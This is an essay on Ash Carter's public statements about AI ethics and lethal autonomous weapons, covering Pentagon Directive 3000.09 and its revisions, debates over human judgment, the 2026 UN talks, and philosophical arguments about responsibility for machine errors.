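# Ash Carter's talks and writing on AI ethics and military autonomy, 2018–2022

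## Carter, the Belfer Center and the Pentagon's 2012 directive

Ashton "Ash" Carter (1954–2022) was an American physicist and defense official who served as Secretary of Defense under President Obama from 2015 to 2017. He then directed the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center at Harvard's Kennedy School, until his death in October 2022. During those years he spoke and wrote repeatedly about artificial intelligence, especially its use in weapons. He held that a human being must answer for every use of lethal force, that this does not require a person to approve each shot, and that engineers can build ethical safeguards into AI systems.

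In November 2012, as Deputy Secretary of Defense, Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. He kept returning to it in his later talks. The department has since revised the directive (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### A physicist in the Pentagon

When Carter started out in elementary particle physics, the field's senior physicists had worked on the Manhattan Project or arrived just after it. He counted Sidney Drell, Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin among his mentors. In *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb*, Carter (2017) recalled that these physicists were proud of the bomb and of nuclear power, but also spent years on remedies for the dangers, including reconnaissance satellites to check arms control agreements and containment vessels for reactors. He concluded that people can steer technical progress but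 not stop it, and that those who understand the technology have a duty to help steer it.

His own career followed that pattern. He took his first Pentagon job in 1981. He concluded that President Reagan's plan for missile defense in space would not work, and under President Clinton he worked on securing the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. By 2010, during the troop surge in Afghanistan, he was Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, in effect the department's chief weapons buyer. He became Deputy Secretary in 2011 and Secretary in 2015. In *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good*, a 2018 lecture published by the Belfer Center, he counted 37 years of continuous service "of one kind or another" with the department.

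As Secretary, Carter tried to rebuild the link between the military and the technology industry. He opened Pentagon outposts in Silicon Valley, Boston and Austin, and set up an advisory board under Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. When Google employees later refused to work on AI for the Pentagon, Carter used the 2018 lecture to urge them to reconsider. He wanted them to help find solutions, as the atomic scientists had, and asked who was better placed to steer the Pentagon in the right direction.

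At the Belfer Center, Carter led the Technology and Public Purpose project (TAPP), with Laura Manley as director. The project worked on the same problem of making new technology serve the public good. He chose "public purpose" over "public policy" because "policy" suggested action by government alone, and he thought companies and engineers had to provide part of the solution. Weapons were a small part of this agenda. The 2018 lecture covers social media, gene editing and the future of work, and has only a few paragraphs on autonomous weapons.

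### The talks and essays, 2018 to 2022

Carter's main public statements on AI ethics in this period, in order, are these:

- August 2018, Aspen, Colorado. He gave the Ernest May Lecture to the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum. The Belfer Center published an essay adapted from it.
- January 23, 2019, a TAPP event. He gave the opening remarks at "Responsible AI: A Guide to the Future", ahead of a keynote by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. The Belfer Center's *Responsible AI* is a short report of the proceedings.
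- February 28, 2019, Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He sat on a panel called "Computing for the People: Ethics and AI". The agenda from MIT (2019) names the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman as moderator. The video went up the next day as the Belfer Center's *Ash Carter at MIT* (2019).
- June 2019, Belfer Center. He recorded an interview for GZERO Media, a news company founded by the political scientist Ian Bremmer.
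- Autumn 2019 (probable date), Stanford University. He held a public conversation with Joe Felter, a former Pentagon official.
- Autumn 2020, Council on Foreign Relations. He took part in a panel for this American foreign policy think tank.
- Autumn 2020, *Brave New Planet*. He was a guest on this podcast, which the geneticist Eric Lander hosted for the audio company Pushkin, for an episode on lethal autonomous weapons.
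- Spring 2022, *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Carter (2022), in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, set out an engineering approach to the subject in ten pages.

The date of the Stanford conversation is an inference from the two men's discussion of the decision to remove US troops from northern Syria, which President Trump announced in October 2019. *Former Secretary of Defense Ash Carter Reflects on Government and Tech*, a write-up by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, which hosted the conversation, is undated.

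Of these events, only the "Responsible AI" event and the GZERO recording belong to the Belfer Center, although it also published or republished some of what Carter said elsewhere. The items also differ in form, which matters when comparing his wording over time. He could revise the Aspen and *Daedalus* texts before they appeared. The Stanford and "Responsible AI" remarks survive as a few quotations chosen by someone else, so the reporter may have left out a qualification that Carter made.

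### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is mainly about preventing accidents. Its stated aim is to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less damaging. These are uses of force that harm people or objects the human operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The causes it lists include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

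The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator." Weapons that a person watches and can override, which the directive calls "human-supervised," also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" particular targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank the ones a person has chosen, time the shot and guide the munition, as long as a person decides what to hit.

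One definition depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its users intend, so the two are not exact opposites. A homing missile that locks on to its target only after launch could lock on to the wrong ship, but the directive classes it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the target they chose. The same missile can therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how people use it.

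Weapons in both classes must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack before it happens. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy and that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Carter's later summaries of the directive were stricter than the text he had signed.

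The directive adds more concrete duties to this loose standard. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within a time that fits the commander's intentions, or else break off or seek further human input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, switch functions on and off, and get "traceable feedback on system status." People who authorize, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. These duties apply before and during an attack. The directive has no procedure for deciding who must answer afterwards if the weapon kills the wrong people, the question that came to occupy Carter most.

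Three kinds of weapon can go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. If one sits on an unmanned platform, it must not start choosing its own targets when communications fail.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a manned base or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons do not select humans as targets. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to stop it would fit.
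- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against equipment.

Any other use of autonomy in a weapon needs the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. In the 2012 text they were the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics (Carter's old job) and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development, they had to be satisfied with the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they had to see evidence that the finished weapon, its controls and its training let people exercise the required judgment. In cases of urgent military need, they could ask the Deputy Secretary, Carter's post when he signed the directive, to waive everything except the legal review.

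The directive therefore does not forbid an autonomous weapon that targets people. Such a weapon falls outside the exemptions, so anyone who wants to build one needs approval from the three officials. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones, among other things.

It is hard to tell what effect the senior review has had. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. When campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The review may have been so demanding that nobody applied, but reviews may also have taken place in secret, or program managers may have designed their weapons to stay inside the exemptions.

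### The 2023 reissue

A May 2017 change to the directive updated only titles and references. The first substantial revision came on January 25, 2023, three months after Carter's death, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new text to replace his. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023) and that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch agreed that the revision was not radical and judged it inadequate for that reason. Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original, called it the first major update since 2012 (Scharre, 2023).

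The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the human judgment standard and the double review. Most of the additions are procedural. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense, and added a flow chart for deciding which weapons need senior review and a working group to advise on those decisions. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the Chairman as a reviewer. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering now joins the review before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins the review before fielding. If engineers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, the weapon may need a new review.

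The 2012 directive never mentioned AI by name, but the updated directive has provisions for it. Weapons that use AI must conform to the five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first principle, that personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI, is closer to Carter's theme than anything in the 2012 directive, which he signed. Designers must also use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article, quoted a defense official who expected AI to play "an increasing role in a range of systems."

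Other edits loosened the rules or moved their edges:

- The exemption for supervised defensive weapons now extends to networked defenses located away from the base they protect, and to weapons that guard remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. These weapons may still select only equipment as targets.
- The rule about lost communications is gone. This matters less than it might seem, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons now excludes any weapon with an autonomous mode. A drone built to pick its own targets when its link failed would have such a mode.
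- The waiver clause no longer sets the legal review apart from the requirements that the Deputy Secretary can waive. A separate paragraph still obliges the military services to carry out legal reviews.
- "Operator" replaces "human operator" in the definitions, although the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The 2012 directive let a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" but did not define the term. A 2023 clarification tightened the policy by limiting the term to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. If an operator sends out a munition to destroy any tank of a given type, the operator has not selected its targets in the directive's sense, so the weapon is autonomous.

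### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The policy came under pressure again in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes removing safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. On June 5, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

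Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the speed. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. He warned of friendly fire, civilian deaths, and adversaries who might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Others focused on the definitions. In late July, while the revision was still pending, Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

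The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished a new text by then. As of early December, the latest confirmed version is from January 2023.

Meanwhile, the department is building an organization to use these weapons in large numbers. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo schedules a new four-star command for unmanned systems to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Under the 2023 text, combatant commanders need senior approval to use or modify a weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions. The head of the new command would need the same approval, unless the rewrite removes that requirement.

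## What Carter meant by a human involved in the decision

Carter usually summed up Directive 3000.09 in a sentence or two, and his summary changed over four years. At first he described more human control than the directive requires. His later summaries were closer to the text but vaguer about what the human does.

### How his wording changed

Carter described the requirement most strictly in his August 2018 Aspen lecture, which the Belfer Center published. He said the directive required "a human being making the decision" for every system that could carry out or assist the use of lethal force, and that there would be "no literal autonomy." He wrongly dated the directive to 2013 or 2014, and the published text includes the error.

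Six months later he used a weaker verb, telling the panel at MIT that "there must be a human involved in the decision," according to MIT's *Making a path to ethical, socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2019). A person can be involved in a decision without making it, but the quotation is too short to show whether Carter intended the difference.

He explained himself more fully that June, when Ian Bremmer interviewed him for GZERO World's *What Makes a Superpower?* (2019). Carter first said flatly that the US military would not have autonomous weapons and that a human being would always be involved. Bremmer asked what would happen when such weapons fought each other too fast for a person to intervene. Carter replied, "I didn't say a person in the loop," and said that involvement frequently means "setting the rules by which the machine will then proceed." He gave the example of a guided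 missile, for which he would write the program and authorize the launch but not do the seeker's calculations on the way to the target. He accepted AI that assists human decisions and said he would "erect a wall" against AI that supplants them.

In autumn 2020, at the Council on Foreign Relations' online panel *The Future of AI, Ethics, and Defense*, Carter ruled out "totally autonomous lethal weapons" and said a human had to be involved "at some stage." He raised the question of what involvement means, but mostly answered by saying what it was not. A person could not be "like a chip in a circuit diagram," and this was not "man in the loop, in that sense." "At some stage" is his loosest wording, because it covers both the commander who orders a strike and an engineer who finished work on the software years before.

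By 2022 Carter was quoting the directive's standard instead of paraphrasing it. In the *Daedalus* essay he noted that the directive does not use the phrase "man in the loop," and he called that formulation "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible." He argued that the whole point of the machine is to work faster and more accurately than people, often with no communication link to them. He ridiculed the image of a person wired into the circuitry "like a living chip." Yet the essay opens with the assurance he gave as Secretary that the Pentagon would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force.

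Carter probably became more careful in his wording without changing his mind. He knew that homing missiles steer themselves, and the directive already allowed for them. But he did not withdraw the 2018 version in any of these later statements, and someone who read only the Aspen lecture could reasonably conclude that US policy required a person to be involved in every decision to fire.

### How the summaries compare with the directive

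The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports." Two of Carter's summaries wrongly suggest that it does. In 2018 he claimed that a human makes the decision for every lethal system, and in 2019 he claimed that there "will not be weapons that are autonomous." The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review and allows the rest to be approved.

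The 2022 assurance about "truly autonomous" systems is harder to judge, because Carter did not define the term. If he meant autonomous weapons as the directive defines them, he was describing his own policy as Secretary. He had the authority to refuse such weapons, but the directive does not prohibit them, and some defensive systems already met its definition. If he meant weapons for which no person had set any rules, the assurance rules out almost no weapons, since someone always writes the software and switches the weapon on.

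He also wrote in 2022 that the Pentagon had "reissued and refined" the guidance several times. By then the directive had been amended only once, in an administrative update in 2017.

His rejection of "in the loop" as a summary of the policy fits the directive's text much better. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment over the use of force means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. Carter told Bremmer something similar about setting rules. Paul Scharre, the directive's lead drafter, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that senior US officers often talk of keeping humans "in the loop," but that this is not official policy.

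Carter's example is a poor fit for his argument, though. The Congressional Research Service uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and counts fire-and-forget missiles among them because a person has chosen the target. In that ordinary sense, a pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft and launches a homing missile at it is in the loop. Carter took the phrase to mean that a person takes part in the machine's calculations, a much stranger demand that is easy to ridicule. His other two reasons against requiring approval for each attack are better, namely that some attacks come too fast and some weapons lose contact with their operators.

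Carter's wording also leaves open which human he meant. The directive requires that "commanders and operators" be able to exercise judgment. In the missile example, Carter spoke as though one person wrote the program and authorized the launch. In practice these are different people, and in 2022 he noted that a missile's software is designed and tested years before its use. An engineer's work would satisfy "a human involved at some stage," but it would not satisfy the directive if the weapon left the commander with nothing to judge.

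### Carter's homing missile

The anti-aircraft missile in the *Daedalus* essay has a seeker in its nose, such as a camera or radar. Onboard computers use the seeker's output to steer the missile, either for the whole flight or for the final approach. Engineers finalize the guidance software and the crew chooses the target aircraft before launch, but the computers determine the missile's path.

Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. Their computers also choose which object in the seeker's view to pursue, and the directive relies on the crew's procedures to keep the wrong objects out of view.

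Carter's criterion works well here because a person chose the target shortly beforehand, and the missile can do little except hit it, miss it or hit something nearby.

### A ship's defenses in automatic mode

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries have had automated defenses against missiles and aircraft since at least the 1980s. On a US Navy warship, people can activate an automatic mode when missiles may arrive from several directions too quickly for a human to respond. The system then detects the threats and shoots them down.

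Here the crew decides when to turn the mode on, and people decide in advance which kinds of objects the system should treat as hostile. The software identifies those objects and determines when to fire at each. Nobody picks the individual targets, so this is an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though the crew can stop it.

Carter's remark about setting the rules fits this case even better than it fits his missile, but his 2018 sentence does not fit it at all. The crew's power to stop the system may also be limited in practice, because an attack too fast for them to approve each shot leaves little time to veto one. Scharre mentioned friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air defense system in 2003. He added that militaries have not used these automatic modes widely in combat, so there is little experience of how well supervision works.

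The wider exemption of 2023 also allows more distance between the weapon and its supervisors. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition of the new text, Scharre (2023) explained that the old rule kept people in the same place as the weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. He also noted that the new text drops the condition that the attack be sudden or massed for weapons defending uncrewed vessels. For those weapons, the exemption no longer depends on the need for speed, which was the main reason for letting the machine choose targets.

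### A loitering weapon such as the Harpy

The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that resembles a small drone with a warhead. It can circle over a wide area for hours, searching for enemy radar signals, and then dive into a radar it detects. The operators set the search area and the kinds of radar signal it should look for. The software determines whether to attack, which radar to attack, and where and when. The operators may not know of any particular radar in the area when they launch the weapon.

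Such a weapon would count as autonomous under the 2023 definition of a "specific target group," because its operators name only a type of radar. To field it, the United States would also need the senior review. Scharre wrote that the term "specific target group" had caused considerable confusion before, and he considered the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text.

The Harpy meets Carter's criterion, since a person sets its rules. His distinction between assisting and supplanting human decisions does not help much either, because one could say that the Harpy assists a commander who has decided to destroy the enemy's radars, or just as well that it supplants the commander's decision about whether to destroy a particular radar at a particular moment.

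### What the criterion leaves open

All three weapons satisfy the requirement that a human be involved, but they differ in how much the human knows about the attack:

| | Homing missile | Ship's defenses in automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Close to the chosen target | Around the ship | A wide search zone |
| Duration | A short flight | As long as the crew leaves the mode on | Up to several hours |
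| Target type | One chosen aircraft | Incoming missiles and aircraft | Any radar with a matching signal |
| Predictability | The crew knows the target, though the seeker may follow a decoy | The crew knows the kind of target, but not which ones will appear | The crew knows the kind of target, but not whether, where or when an attack will happen |

Carter's summaries put no limit on any of these, so a person who set rules for a month-long search across a whole country would still count as "involved."

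The directive does better, though its limits are flexible. The 2023 version adds a limit on geographic area to the original limit on time. According to Scharre, this means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography." Both limits still depend on the commander's intentions, so a commander who intends a long search over a wide area can have one. Senior reviewers must now also confirm that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets.

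The 2023 text is in some ways softer on predictability than the old one. Testing previously had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, and now it must provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre also pointed to a new clause that defines minimizing failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission.

Machine learning makes the problem harder. Carter could say that he wrote the program his missile uses to guide itself. When engineers train software on examples, nobody writes the rule it uses to recognize a tank, so nobody has set that rule in the way Carter described. The military can test the result, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it must test again if learning changes how the system operates. But tests cover only the conditions the testers thought of. Scharre warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that even when a system does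 well in testing, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do."

Scharre also gave a reason to doubt that rules set in advance can replace judgment on the spot. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and they will work out what that means as events unfold. Scharre was not confident that an AI system would understand the consequences of its actions the way soldiers do.

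Carter's criterion might demand little of humans, as Scharre's picture of future warfare shows. Scharre imagined thousands of drones on each side, reacting to each other too quickly for people to follow. Humans might watch like a coach on the sidelines and adjust the general guidance. They would still be setting rules, as Carter required, yet Scharre described this as a world in which humans are "no longer in control of violence and warfare." He expected competition to push militaries in that direction even if they were uncomfortable with it, because a side that decided more slowly could lose to one that made faster but worse decisions.

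### Human judgment or meaningful human control

Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a stricter standard, which they call "meaningful human control." It has no agreed definition, but it generally means that a person must know enough about the target and its surroundings, and have enough power over the weapon, to control the effects of an attack. The person need not approve every shot. A ship's defenses could meet the standard if the crew confined them to incoming missiles, used them briefly and watched them closely. A Harpy is harder to justify because its operators know much less about the place where it will strike.

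The advocates' reasons are partly legal. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Both judgments depend on circumstances that can change. A radar might stand in an empty field when the operators launch a Harpy and have refugees beside it two hours later. The Harpy would detect the radar signal but not the refugees. The Congressional Research Service lists compliance with these two rules among the concerns behind calls for a ban, along with the risk of malfunctions and the question of accountability. It counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that support a ban.

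Human Rights Watch accepts that the Pentagon's phrase reflects the value of human judgment, which the group considers essential for complying with the law. But it objects that the phrase was ambiguous in 2012 and that the Pentagon missed the chance to clarify it in 2023.

The US government defends the ambiguity. In an August 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, it called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. In another paper that year, it argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians.

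The three weapons partly support the first argument. A ship could be sunk if a sailor had to approve each interception, while the same requirement would be little burden for many planned strikes. But the need for flexibility does not explain why the policy should set no minimum level of human control. A treaty could allow different levels of control for different weapons and still forbid some combinations of area, duration and target. The argument about accuracy does not rule out limits either, since a precise weapon can be confined to a small area as easily as an imprecise one.

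Another problem is that the directive lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate. Congress has added some outside scrutiny by requiring the department to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify Congress when it waives the senior review. Lawmakers can learn from these reports what the department has approved, but the reports do not give them a standard for judging it.

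### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of these countries can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules.

The countries missed it. In September, a group of government experts adopted a report that had lost much of its force during drafting, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). A five-day review conference followed in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex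 International, reported that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.

The plan became weaker during the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate." On the last night, treaty supporters dropped their demand that the result be binding. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, they were still asking to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, which were removed by 3:30.

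The final text commits countries to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement," while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate." Activists blamed both Russia and the United States. Løvold also wrote that the two countries had gradually weakened the text together, but the specific objections he described from the last night were Russia's.

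The outcome does not make meaningful human control, or any other standard of human involvement, legally binding. Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Neither country would have to join.

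## Why "the machine did it" is no excuse

Carter held that a person has to answer for the result of a decision to fire, however loosely he described the human's part in making it. To explain why, he imagined a press conference the morning after an airstrike has killed civilians by mistake. Reporters ask the Secretary of Defense how it happened, and he tells them that the machine did it. Carter said he had pictured this scene when planning the 2012 directive.

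Carter told the story several times, with small changes. In the 2018 lecture published by the Belfer Center, the dead are women and children, and he predicted that "I would be crucified." He expected judges to be no more lenient with a designer who cannot explain why a driverless car killed someone. In 2019, on GZERO World, the weapon is "truly autonomous" and the secretary admits that he doesn't know what went wrong. In the 2022 essay, the secretary says "it's not our fault," and Carter called that "unacceptable and immoral."

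The 2018 version is mostly a prediction about the press and the courts. The 2022 version is a moral claim, which needs an argument, since angry reporters can be wrong. Carter never set one out formally, but the story suggests three premises:

1. When the state kills, some person must answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer.
3. A person can answer only if people can find out enough about how the error arose.

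It follows that the military should not use a weapon if nobody could answer for its errors. Answering for an error here means both explaining what happened and bearing the consequences. A person can do one without the other, which is a problem for the third premise.

### Must someone answer?

Carter's own argument for the first premise was political. He told Bremmer that using violence to defend the country is "an inherently public function," and that robots may not exercise it unless a human can explain and defend what happened. The secretary presumably owes this explanation to the citizens in whose name the military acts.

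In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that the military also owes accountability to the people it kills. He wrote that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin," and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also worried that nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying who committed it. Sparrow accepted that sometimes no one is to blame for an accident. He objected to weapons that make this the usual outcome, which is more reasonable than demanding that someone be blamed for every accident.

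Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, put more weight on the number of deaths. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argued that if robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, there might be a "moral imperative" to use them. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, and engineers can build it without fear or anger. It also need not cling to a first impression under stress, as people do. Arkin noted that this tendency may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

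In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin also cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and even fewer of the marines (38%) thought that troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect.

The survey's evidence that people often behave badly in war doesn't establish that machines would behave better. Arkin had tested his prototype only in simulation and expected success "not soon and not easily." Much of the misconduct he described comes from anger or contempt, while Carter's imagined strike is an honest mistake, which makes the *Vincennes* a closer parallel.

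If Arkin's hope came true, and a weapon killed half as many civilians as a human crew would, but nobody could explain the errors it still made, an absolute version of Carter's first premise would require the military to give up the weapon and accept the extra deaths. Arkin, too, wrote that a human must always bear responsibility, and he listed assigning it clearly among the "daunting problems" still to be solved. Carter thought the benefits of AI could far outweigh its ethical risks. Both men wanted fewer deaths and a person who answers for them, but neither said which the military should choose if it could not have both.

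### Can a machine answer?

The second premise is the least controversial. Sparrow defended it by arguing that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. He thought a robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to spare soldiers' lives.

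Peter Asaro, who chairs the Stop Killer Robots campaign, made a related point on Privacy International's *War Machines feat Stop Killer Robots and PAX*, a podcast recorded in March 2026. He argued that machines are not legal or moral agents, however capable they become.

A machine's logs may show what its sensors detected and when it fired, and a defense secretary could use them to help explain the strike, but a person still has to bear the consequences.

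### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's main argument was that if a weapon is autonomous enough, there may be no person who can fairly be held responsible either. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

His example is more extreme than Carter's. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. Sparrow considered the people one might put on trial:

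- The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, much as an officer does when ordering artillery fire. Sparrow thought this comparison worked for weapons that are merely unpredictable. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, however, the officer is punished for choices that he or she did not control.

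Sparrow compared such a weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but not mature enough to take the blame. He concluded that using these weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who is held responsible for them.

Carter's homing missile is nothing like this, and Sparrow grouped the autonomous weapons of 2007 with other long-range weapons that may go astray. But part of the problem Sparrow described arises even if the weapon has no aims of its own, because engineers may not be able to predict what trained software will mistake for a target. Sparrow also pointed out that human approval doesn't remove the difficulty. A fighter pilot may decide to shoot because an AI system has labeled a friendly aircraft as hostile, and it is then unclear how much the pilot is to blame.

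### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a different failure, in which someone who had little control is blamed. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

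Her examples are well-known accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a key tank, and managers had ignored a filter that kept causing trouble, but newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots crashed the plane into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem, and the design of the controls kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

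In the third case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognize her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

Elish studied public perceptions of blame in a few selected accidents, so her work does not show how common misplaced blame is. But it does raise a difficulty for Carter's story, in which the secretary faces the cameras the morning after a strike. That may be a good time to accept responsibility, but it is a poor time to decide whose mistake it was. Elish expected misplaced blame to take shape immediately after a highly publicized accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about it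 nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer.

Carter had the secretary of defense face the cameras rather than the operator, which gives the operator some protection from blame. But his requirement that a human be "involved" could still make the operator a scapegoat. Asaro described what he called "meaningless human control," in which a computer proposes a target, a light comes on, and a person presses the button without being able to examine the evidence. An inquiry could later name that person as the decision-maker.

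### The reply open to Carter

Some of Carter's remarks suggest a reply to Sparrow and Elish, though he did not answer them directly. He told Bremmer that he was "ethically accountable" for the decision in his guided missile example, and that leaders can never claim to have stepped back from that responsibility. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2020, he said he would feel responsible if US forces killed women and children while he was secretary.

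The rest is inference. Carter could argue that a secretary answers for the decision to field a weapon and authorize its use, whatever the weapon then does. Someone would always be responsible, and junior operators would be less exposed to blame, provided the secretary really accepted it. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens responded to Sparrow by proposing a similar idea, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous machines do.

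This answers Sparrow's worry about the officer fairly well. Someone who takes a cabinet post knowing its terms has less reason to complain than a captain who was ordered to use the weapon. But a secretary could accept the blame and resign without learning why the strike went wrong. The relatives would know who was responsible but still have no explanation. The third premise therefore holds for explaining an error but not for bearing the consequences.

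Carter was also vague about consequences. He told Bremmer he was comfortable defending every decision he had made as secretary, "even when they didn't work out perfectly," but he did not say what penalty a secretary should face for a decision he could not defend.

### From transparency to reasonable effort

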